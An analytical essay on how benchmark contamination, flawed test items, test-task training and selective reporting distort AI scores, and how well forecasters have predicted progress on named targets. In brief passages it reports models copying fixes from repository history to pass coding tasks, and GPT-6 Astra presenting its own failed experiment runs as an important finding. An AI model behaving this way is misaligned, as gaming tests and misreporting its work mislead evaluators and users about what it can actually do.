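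That percentage applies only to the hard problems. It comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If a model without inside knowledge failed all 82, it could score at most about 84%, three points above the record.

The first evidence of contamination came when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. For some problems, all three reproduced details of the original fix that they could hardly have guessed.

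Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the whole six-month gain. Earlier models may have memorized some of the same answers, though, so memorization may not explain the gain. OpenAI did not estimate how many points it added. When a test is unfair, a model that has memorized the answer can pass where a good engineer would fail.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. The other broken tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark, mostly have instructions that omit or misstate something the tests check. In one task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent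 of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two.

A model that followed the instructions exactly and failed every task whose instructions were wrong or incomplete would score about 75%. The best model scored higher, so it probably passed some of those tasks. It may have worked out the missing details from the surrounding code, which is a real skill. But the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already found some models copying solutions from the projects' stored history.

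Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without a public audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. The second score would show how many points depend on bad questions, a figure missing from OpenAI's audit. Few benchmarks seem ready for such an audit. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had reviewed eight more benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

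### The same questions in other words

Researchers can look for memorised answers by rewording questions and testing the models again. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) did this in *WinoWhat* with 1,267 questions from WinoGrande, a large benchmark based on the Winograd schemas. They had AI models rewrite each sentence so that the blank came at the end, then chose the best version of each by hand and corrected 433 of those versions. They dropped 82 questions that broke the rules of the format.

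They also reworded two samples of 100 questions. One came from the part of WinoGrande whose answers are secret, and the other from the original Winograd schemas, which have been on the web for years. The table shows the average scores of ten older models from Meta and Google. Guessing would score 50%.

| Questions | Original wording | Reworded | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, public answers | 68.7% | 59.4% | 9.3 |
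| WinoGrande, secret answers | 67.9% | 58.5% | 9.4 |
| Original Winograd schemas | 81.9% | 58.0% | 23.9 |

Models lost as much on the WinoGrande questions with secret answers as on those with public ones, which suggests that memorization doesn't explain the drop, though it seems a more plausible explanation for the original schemas. Gevers and colleagues also tested two families of models whose training data anyone can inspect, Meta's LLaMA 1 and Pythia. The LLaMA 1 data contained 22 of the public WinoGrande questions, and the models did not do significantly better on those. The largest Pythia model fell from 63% to 52%, even though its training data contained none of the public questions.

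About 58% of the original schemas appear in the text used to train LLaMA 1, and around 30% in the text used to train Pythia. If memorization explained the large loss, LLaMA 1 should have lost more than Pythia, but both families lost between 24 and 25 points on average. This comparison isn't conclusive, because Pythia's scores on the reworded schemas were close to what guessing would give and could hardly have fallen further.

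The change in scoring may explain more. In the original format, a computer puts each noun in the blank and measures the probability the model gives to the words that follow. For the trophy and the suitcase, it would compare the probability of "is too big" after each noun. When the blank comes last, no words follow it, so the computer measures the probability of the noun itself. A noun may then score higher just because it is more common. Gevers and colleagues think their method measures understanding better, but acknowledge that the change could explain the drop.

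Scores depend heavily on the scoring method. Google reported 83.7% on WinoGrande for its largest Gemma 2 model, while Gevers and colleagues measured 66% on the original wording. That gap is about twice the average loss from rewording, although Google may have used a different set of the questions. WinoWhat is therefore good evidence that these scores are fragile, but weak evidence that models had memorised WinoGrande. Scoring both wordings the same way, for example by asking the model to choose between the two nouns, would better separate memorisation from the effect of the scoring method.

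### Practice for the test

Developers can keep every test question out of the training data and still prepare a model for the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a set of 1,535 training tasks for AI agents that work by typing commands. The developers compared every task with 3,251 questions from tests such as Terminal-Bench, looking for exact copies, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can catch test questions that leaked into the training data, but a model can still benefit from practising on tasks of the same type. That practice may be a good way to teach a useful skill.

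Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt measured that benefit in *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (2024). They compared open models from before and after November 2023 on multiple-choice general knowledge questions and school mathematics problems. Newer models scored higher than older ones pretrained with the same amount of compute, which suggested that developers had found better ways to train.

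The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same set of test-style practice questions before testing it. The older models gained more, presumably because many newer ones had already had such practice. The newer models' lead at equal computing essentially disappeared, and with it the apparent improvement in how well developers used their computing. Models with more pretraining still did better than models with less, so the scores continued to reflect a real difference.

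If a little practice raises an older model's score to match a newer one's, the ability to reach that score existed earlier than the leaderboard suggested.

Customers rarely fine-tune a model before asking it a question, so a model that needs no preparation is more useful to them than one that does. But the practice helps only if it carries over to customers' questions. Learning how multiple-choice exams work, for example, makes a model little more useful to a customer who never sets one.

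### Famous mistakes and favourable comparisons

Developers can also fix a well-known mistake without fixing its cause. In 2024 people shared screenshots of chatbots miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A developer could correct that answer by training on a few examples containing the word, and the model might still miscount the letters in "cranberry". On its own, a correct answer to a famous question is therefore poor evidence that the weakness has gone. Outsiders can rarely see what a company has trained on, so the best check is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the results.

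Choosing which results to publish can raise a score without changing the model. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, all of which would get 70% on a very long test. It tests each on 200 questions, where chance typically moves a score by about three points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the ten will score about 75% on average. The company can truthfully publish that figure.

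The choice of test also affects how products rank. In June 2026 the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test in its index of programming agents. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on the discarded test, against 64 to 84 on the others. Replacing one faulty test reversed the ranking, so a company that picks its own tests has plenty of freedom to make its products look better. Deveci and Ataman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often report different benchmarks, which makes such choices harder to spot.

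When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it reported that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine that involved a fallback model. Epoch AI published a comparison the same day with the opposite result.

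### Level on the index, apart at work

Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

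The tasks include designing graphics and planning research. Graders apply the same requirements they would to an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that a score of 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to that point, because they may have met the easier requirements first. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It presented those failures as an important finding about the models. An employer would reject that work even if most of the code was correct.

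In October, the companies' previous models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both scored 65% on Epoch's tasks. Models that nearly tied on the index therefore tied on Epoch's tasks in one round and were far apart in the next. This is not enough evidence to conclude that OpenAI had trained for benchmarks and Anthropic had not.

Averaging can produce this pattern without any special training. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the overall index and Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. Two models with the same average can have quite different strengths, and an employer may need only some of them.

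The workplace test is also small, with 11 tasks in the October round, according to Mantell and Stewart. With so few tasks, a 17-point difference could come from one model doing much better on four or five of them. Epoch also chose and graded the tasks, and another employer's work might favour the other model. Still, the results are good evidence that an index of benchmarks can miss differences that matter to an employer. Hong and colleagues give several reasons for such gaps, including training for the benchmark and the habit of testing what is easy to grade.

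### From a video to a service

For robots and cars, part of the missing ability is dependability. Waymo began as Google's driverless-car project a few years after the desert race. Holson told Scientific American that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009 but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Waymo had already opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, so the wait from early road driving to a public service was about 11 years there and 15 for a customer like Holson.

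A taxi service has to be far more dependable than a car that finishes one desert race. Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for every death on the road. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier, a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death. Better software can reduce crashes, but the company still needs a great deal of driving to prove it.

Household robots face a similar problem. Holson warned that the robots that did his chores might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimated that each step towards handling such variety takes about ten times as much data as the last. At that rate, the eight hours of recordings for turning a sock inside out would become 80 hours for the next step and 800 for the one after. Even so, the videos led him to shorten his forecast for the arrival of home robots from at least 15 years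 to at least six.

Robots can enter service sooner where people control the surroundings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. A factory can deliver the same parts to the same place and have someone deal with the mistakes. At that rate, a home robot that attempted 20 chores a day would fail nearly once a day, and some failures could be dangerous, such as spilling a pan of hot water.

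### Scores that follow ability

Training for a target can still teach a model something general. For example, training RoBERTa on WinoGrande raised its scores on both the Winograd schemas and COPA, a test of cause and effect.

Deveci and Ataman found a similar pattern across many benchmarks. When a company's new model improved on one test, it generally improved on others of the same type. This would happen if models were gaining broad skills, but also if companies practised for every well-known mathematics test at once. They also noticed that scores often drop when a harder benchmark appears, but, as with the third version of ARC, such a drop doesn't prove that the earlier scores came from practice.

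A benchmark that measures ability well in the middle of its range can measure it poorly near the top. OpenAI describes SWE-bench Verified as a strong signal of progress in the period after its release. That is plausible, because most of the 500 problems were fair and a weak model still had many of them left to solve. By the time the best model scored 74.9%, it was failing about 125 problems, and up to 82 of those were flawed.

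Better evidence comes from work that clients would pay for. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the models themselves don't account for the whole gain.

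Like the benchmarks, these figures show that AI is improving quickly, but they suggest a much lower level of ability than a score of 80% on a programming test does. Some of this progress is already useful at work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

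## How forecasts of named targets have turned out

Forecasters' mistakes may also show whether naming a target speeds up progress toward it. Forecasters who overlook the extra work that a famous target attracts should predict dates that are too late for famous targets but roughly right for others. Those who underestimate AI progress in general should predict dates that are too late for both.

### MATH and MMLU

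In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and the recognition of pictures altered to fool the system. Paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted each score for the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

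Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had considered both outcomes very unlikely. Video scores also rose somewhat faster than predicted, but scores on the altered pictures rose more slowly. All four benchmarks were public, so forecasters do not always underestimate progress on a public target.

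The MATH error was so large because Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50% on the exact day the forecasts came due. If Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters had given such a jump almost no chance of happening at any time that year. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the 2026 score, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%. Steinhardt's group had chosen a test that looked far from solved. When the group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

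Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 for the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result of 86.4% at the 66th, so he had expected slightly too much on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts both as further underestimates, but he overestimated the MATH result. Users of Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, did about as well as Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5% in July.

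The two scores rose for different reasons. OpenAI reached 69.6% on MATH by fine-tuning its GPT-4 model on mathematics. GPT-4 reached 86.4% on MMLU without fine-tuning for the test, mostly because it was larger and had trained on more data. Hypermind's worse error in the second year was therefore on MMLU, where the score rose mostly because of general progress.

In a larger tournament in 2022, 169 people forecast the 2024 scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given a 21.4% chance to the eventual MATH outcome and 25% to the MMLU one, while the superforecasters had given 9.3% and 7.2%. These low forecasts did not come from a general pessimism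 about technology, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Some forecasts were also out of date. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would pass 55% by 2024. Steinhardt says this was because they failed to anticipate Minerva, which reached 50% at about the time they were making their forecasts.

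### A tournament with other kinds of question

Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, economic indicators and the number of papers researchers would publish. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Each had attracted between 25 and 100 forecasters.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters had no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. But they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that error could be chance. One would expect this pattern if the forecasters had ignored the possibility that naming a target speeds up progress toward it.

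The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the other questions were poor measures of general AI progress. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. The number of new papers over six months depends heavily on when conferences take place. The relevant comparison would be with AI abilities that had no benchmark, but no category covered these.

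The forecasts were also not very good. On a scale where zero means no better than treating every value as equally likely, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict that year's results, and 421 replied. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

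| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

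The forecasts were about right on two benchmarks, predicted too little progress on two and predicted too much on one. The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks. The record jumped from 2% to about 25% when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Forecasts made before the announcement were much too low, and those made afterwards were slightly too high.

A few of the forecasters who explained their reasoning expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because companies optimise their models for it and quote the score in announcements. The median forecast was seven points too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held the score down, because it estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. But OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in about 16% of the problems, so the forecasters may have judged the companies' effort correctly but overestimated how high a score the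 test allowed.

On Cybench, many forecasters thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking looks dangerous. That was one reason their forecast was 20 points too low.

The forecasters also underestimated revenue, where there was no test to train for. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error, but a forecaster who had the correct one and expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only about $19 billion. They overestimated how worried Americans would be about technology, expecting 2% to name it as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

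### The 2016 expert survey

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. In her appeal for ideas, Grace (2016) requested a mix of near and distant tasks, as well as tasks fairly close to existing projects. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander compared the year by which the researchers gave each milestone a 50% chance with what had happened by June 2023.

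Nine of the milestones closely matched a regular AI contest or standard benchmark that existed in 2016: translation, transcribing speech, reading aloud, answering factual questions, poker, StarCraft, Angry Birds and two involving Atari games. The other 23, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, had no contest or benchmark so well established. Some cases are debatable. The Putnam mathematics competition, for example, is famous, but it belongs with the 23 because it is for students, not machines.

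| Position in June 2023 | Contest or benchmark in 2016 | No established contest or benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reached four or five years early | 1 | 5 |
| Reached within a year of the forecast | 2 | 3 |
| Due by 2023 but not reached | 4 | 2 |
| Due later and not reached | 2 | 13 |
| Total | 9 | 23 |

In the first group, machines transcribed speech as well as people in 2022, four years earlier than predicted. They mastered poker in 2019, as predicted, and factual questions in 2022, a year later than predicted. In the second group, they wrote simple Python programs in 2021 and answered open-ended questions in 2022, though the experts had expected both in 2026. They wrote school essays in 2023, as predicted.

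If the experts had ignored the effect of public contests, targets in the first group should have been met early more often than those in the second. They were not, but the groups are far too small to support a conclusion. The groups also covered different subjects. Five of the nine were games, and the blog Planned Obsolescence notes that the experts were generally too optimistic about games and robots and too pessimistic about language.

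Another problem is that AI may be able to do a task before anybody demonstrates it. The experts were 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best Angry Birds players by 2023, and as of June 2023 it had not. But Grace had asked when a leading laboratory could do each task within a year if it chose to, and a grader can see only whether somebody has done it. The leading laboratories have shown little interest in the yearly Angry Birds contest for AI, which began in 2012, and they might have been able to win years ago.

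Graders still disagree about several milestones. DeepMind's StarCraft program ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019 but did not reliably beat the best. People have also argued over whether ChatGPT's essays deserved high marks, and whether a conventional sorting program satisfies a milestone that seems to require a neural network. Alexander counted 11 milestones as reached, but a stricter or more generous grader could reasonably have counted anywhere from seven to 15.

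The accuracy of the 2016 forecasts may also have been partly luck. Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022 with mostly different researchers, and their forecasts were much less accurate. They expected AI to master poker in 2027, although it had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years. Alexander suspects that many experts choose a delay that matches how hard a task sounds, whatever year they are asked. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later.

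The largest error was in predicting when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. It did so in 2026, about 40 years earlier than the 2016 experts expected. The 2022 group expected it in 2037.

### Olympiad gold and the Millennium problems

In 2016, Grace's draft list included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Winning gold there later became one of the most popular subjects for AI forecasts.

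| Forecasters | When they forecast | Chance of AI gold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher | By early 2022 | Under 8% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | By early 2022 | Over 16% |
| Superforecasters in the 169-person tournament | 2022 | 2.3% |
| Experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 8.6% |
| About 2,900 traders on Manifold, a play-money market | Before the July 2025 contest | 45% |

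The first two figures come from Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which Manifold set up to settle a disagreement between the two men. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025, so most of the people who made forecasts in 2022 were badly wrong. The Manifold traders did better, but they had seen a Google DeepMind system reach the silver standard a year earlier.

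Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". If so, the forecasters' main mistake was to underestimate general progress. The contest's fame still affected the demonstration. Wei called gold a "longstanding grand challenge", and OpenAI gave the model the same time limits as the students.

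The equivalent medal in programming also came earlier than forecast. On qumeric's *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (2022), a Metaculus question about the International Olympiad in Informatics, 41 forecasters expected it in late November 2025. Metaculus dates it to 3 February 2025, nearly ten months sooner.

The forecasts for the Millennium problems were much less accurate. In 2020 a Metaculus user, isinlor, asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* By November 2025, 230 people had answered, and their combined estimate was 38%. OpenAI's agents solved the next problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. One event can't show that 38% was a bad estimate, since things with a 38% chance happen often. The timing forecasts were clearly worse. A group of 61 people had expected the next solution in September 2031, and the early end of their range was October 2028. Another 21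 had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059, and it came 33 years earlier.

Mathematicians were just as surprised. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even this weaker result in his lifetime (*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, 2026). The full proof followed about six weeks later.

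### When the question rests on a named test

Forecasters need a clear rule for deciding who was right, so they often borrow a contest's rules. A forecaster who is right about AI can therefore still get the question wrong under those rules.

Nearly a thousand traders on the betting site Polymarket bet on whether AI would win Olympiad gold in 2025. According to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, the bet would pay out only if one of two named contests, the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, showed that an AI had won. The AIMO Prize is for openly shared models, which rules out the private models that reached gold standard in July. The last recorded trades valued a "yes" at a tenth of a cent on the dollar. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the organisers of the same two contests. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was similar but required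 an open-source AI, so it stayed open after July, with an estimate of August 2026.

The forecasting questions about the Millennium Prize Problems may take years to settle. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann proof, and its president says the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On another Metaculus question, forecasters predict when an AI "operating independently" will solve one of the problems and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof might never count toward that question, because a person, Levent Alpöge, directed the work.

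Organisers also change their tests. In July 2025 a major OSWorld update changed most of its tasks, so the 2025 forecasters had predicted scores on an earlier version of the test. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its official risk categories that year, so the AI Digest had to cancel a question about it. Even tests that stay the same need rules about which results count. OpenAI had a better MATH result than 69.6% in June 2023, but Steinhardt's contest excluded it because the system had trained on material the rules did not allow.

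Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI" has several of these problems at once. It asks when a single system will do well on the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences called Winograd schemas, learn an old Atari game and pass a Turing test, for which it refers to the Loebner Prize. Models passed 90% on Winograd schemas in 2019. The Loebner contest has not taken place since that year, so forecasters have to argue about what would have won it. GPT-4.5 fooled most people in five-minute conversations in 2025, but a stricter judge could ask for longer ones.

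A laboratory also has little reason to train its best model on a 1980s video game. When researchers lose interest in a test, more time can pass between AI being able to pass it and someone demonstrating that. Forecasters answering a question based on the test are then increasingly predicting whether anyone will run it.

The forecasters seem to have paid little attention to these details. Alexander writes that their expected date for this question fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 came out, rose by about 15 years, and then dropped sharply around April 2022, when Google published a larger language model. The expected date for a harder question, which includes assembling a Lego set, moved in much the same way, so forecasters were probably revising their view of AI as a whole rather than of the particular tests.

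### Did forecasters forget the pull of the target?

The Metaculus tournament is the best evidence that public benchmarks sped up progress toward their own targets, because its forecasters underestimated the speed of progress only on benchmarks. Several of the largest errors elsewhere, such as Hypermind's second miss on MMLU and the 2025 revenue forecast, suggest that forecasters underestimated AI in general. Some of the 2025 forecasters had also considered how companies treat well-known tests.

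The two explanations are hard to separate, because almost every question about AI's abilities needs a public test to settle it. Hardly any forecasts cover how well AI would do on tests nobody had heard of.

The randomised trial of published and secret benchmarks could also collect forecasts. The organisers would show forecasters both benchmarks in each pair, say which one they were about to publish, and ask them to predict models' scores on each. Suppose the forecasters predicted 40% on both, and models later scored 60% on the secret benchmark and 65% on the published one. The forecasters would have underestimated general AI progress by 20 points and the effect of publishing the benchmark by another five.

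## How to adjust a forecast for a widely cited target

Until somebody runs such a trial, forecasters have to estimate the effect of naming piece by piece. They can decide what counts as success, split the expected time into parts, shorten only the parts that naming affects, and convert the new total into a probability. The numbers in the example below are illustrative, because nobody has measured most of them for an AI target.

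### Settle what counts as success

The forecaster should write down which version of the test counts, who may enter, who has to run it, and the highest possible score. In the AI Digest's survey about 2025, some forecasts for RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven machine-learning tasks, were above the highest possible average score. Epoch AI calculated from the survey's own notes that this maximum was about 1.82.

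The final RE-Bench result of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and covered only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them. Forecasters were therefore partly predicting which models someone would test.

The starting score also needs checking. The survey first gave the record on SWE-bench Verified as 55%. The organisers updated that figure several weeks later, after OpenAI's o3 had reached 71.7%. Some forecasters reasoned from the old figure, which was nearly 17 points too low.

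### Split the time into parts

The time until someone meets a target has three parts. General progress is the time until models, computers or robots are good enough for a team to adapt them to the task. Task-specific work is the time a team then needs to collect data and develop methods. Waiting is the time until somebody tries.

General progress and task-specific work together determine the capability date, and waiting is the time between that date and the demonstration. Work that takes only modest effort, such as collecting nine hours of recordings for a robot chore, comes after the capability date, so it counts as waiting.

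Naming a task barely changes general progress, because companies have many other reasons to improve their general models. But it can bring more people to the task-specific work and prompt somebody to try sooner. Suppose effort on the task-specific work rises by a factor *m*, and the speed of the work grows as *m*^*k*. Doubling the effort would halve the time if *k* were 1 and save no time if *k* were 0. The usual assumption is a value in between, because people duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way.

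Write *G* for the years of general progress, *S* for the years of task-specific work without naming, and *W* for the years of waiting after naming. The expected time for a named task is then

*T* = *G* + *S* / *m*^*k* + *W*

Suppose a task would take five years if nobody named it, and that naming it quadruples the effort and cuts the wait from a year to three months. If *k* is 0.5, the task-specific work takes half as long, because four to the power 0.5 is 2.

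| Part | Years if unnamed | Years if named |
|---|---|---|
| General progress | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Task-specific work | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Waiting for someone to try | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 5.0 | 3.45 |

To get a probability, the forecaster can treat each total, *T* years, as the median time to success and assume a constant hazard, meaning that a task nobody has done yet has the same chance of being done in any month. The chance of success within two years is then 1 − 2^(−2/*T*), which is 24% for the unnamed task and 33% for the named one.

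A constant hazard is a crude assumption for a task that still needs more than two years of general progress, because it makes success as likely next month as in a month three years from now, if the task is still unsolved then. If instead the parts follow one another, and each ends at random with the average duration in the table, the chance of success within two years is 13% without naming and 33% with it. The choice of curve matters a great deal for short deadlines, so a forecaster should try more than one.

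Adding the parts together also assumes that nobody can start the task-specific work until general progress is complete. If teams could do all of that work while they waited for better models, the unnamed task would take 3.4 years, and naming it would save only nine months.

### How much extra effort helps

Economists have estimated *k* for whole countries and for a few single projects. In their usual model, a technology's growth rate is *θA*^(−*β*)*I*^*k*, where *A* is its current level, *I* is the research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. With constant effort, going from level *A*₀ to level *A*₁ takes

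*t* = (*A*₁^*β* − *A*₀^*β*) / (*βθI*^*k*)

Naming a fixed target changes only the effort *I*, so multiplying that effort by *m* divides the time to reach the target by *m*^*k*, as in the forecasting formula. The forecaster doesn't need to know how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Most published estimates of *k* are low. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. The average was higher among studies that measured research effort by labour and lower among those that covered only rich countries. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.10 to 0.85, nearly all below 0.5.

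Many of these estimates come from national data, which are a poor guide to a single contest. If *k* were 0.2, a thousand researchers would work only about four times as fast as one, which is hard to believe for a project that a team can easily divide.

The chess program Stockfish is a closer parallel to an AI benchmark, because its developers test proposed changes automatically on a shared system. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) compared the number of tests per day with the program's improvement and estimated *k* at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. The same approach failed for the US economy, where it gave 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. Research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data provided only about as much information as three independent observations.

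Even the chess estimate could be wrong in either direction, because developers may work more or less on a program depending on how promising it looks. If developers run more tests when an improvement is already close, the tests will seem more productive than they are. Estimates for benchmarks have the same problem when many researchers start working on one that is about to be solved.

Experiments with AI agents avoid that difficulty because the experimenter decides how many agents work on a problem. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system that enters machine-learning contests and is ranked against the human competitors. Eight agents working for 3 hours reached an average percentile of 59.9, while one agent working for 24 hours reached 56.8. Using eight times as many agents therefore cut the time needed about eightfold, which implies a *k* of about 1.

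Adding agents soon made almost no difference. After 24 hours, four agents had reached 71.2 and eight had reached 71.8. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so any exact value of *k* is unreliable, but a single constant clearly doesn't fit.

Sharing results also mattered. When the agents couldn't build on one another's solutions, eight of them improved quickly at first, then levelled off at about the score one agent eventually reached alone. A contest that makes winners publish their code, as the ARC Prize does, should therefore gain more from extra entrants than a race between secretive companies would.

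*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why a constant *k* must fail for very large increases in effort. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The formula has no such limit, so with a *k* of 0.5, a millionfold increase in effort would cut a year of work to under nine hours.

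Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Trammell notes that little research has addressed this question, so the 0.5 in the example is a guess between the national estimates and the results for small groups of agents.

The effort factor *m* is just as uncertain. In the farm machinery contests, a gold medal was associated with about 2.4 times as many entries during the rotation years, without adjusting for any extra prize money. A factor of four is therefore high for a medal in an established field, but it could be far too low for a task that only one or two people were working on. Newcomers may also be less skilled than existing participants, in which case a headcount will overstate the increase in effort.

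### Vary the inputs

The table shows how the example changes with different assumptions. General progress takes 2.4 years in every row.

| Assumption | *m* | *k* | Years of waiting | Total years | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody names the task | 1 | – | 1 | 5.00 | 24% |
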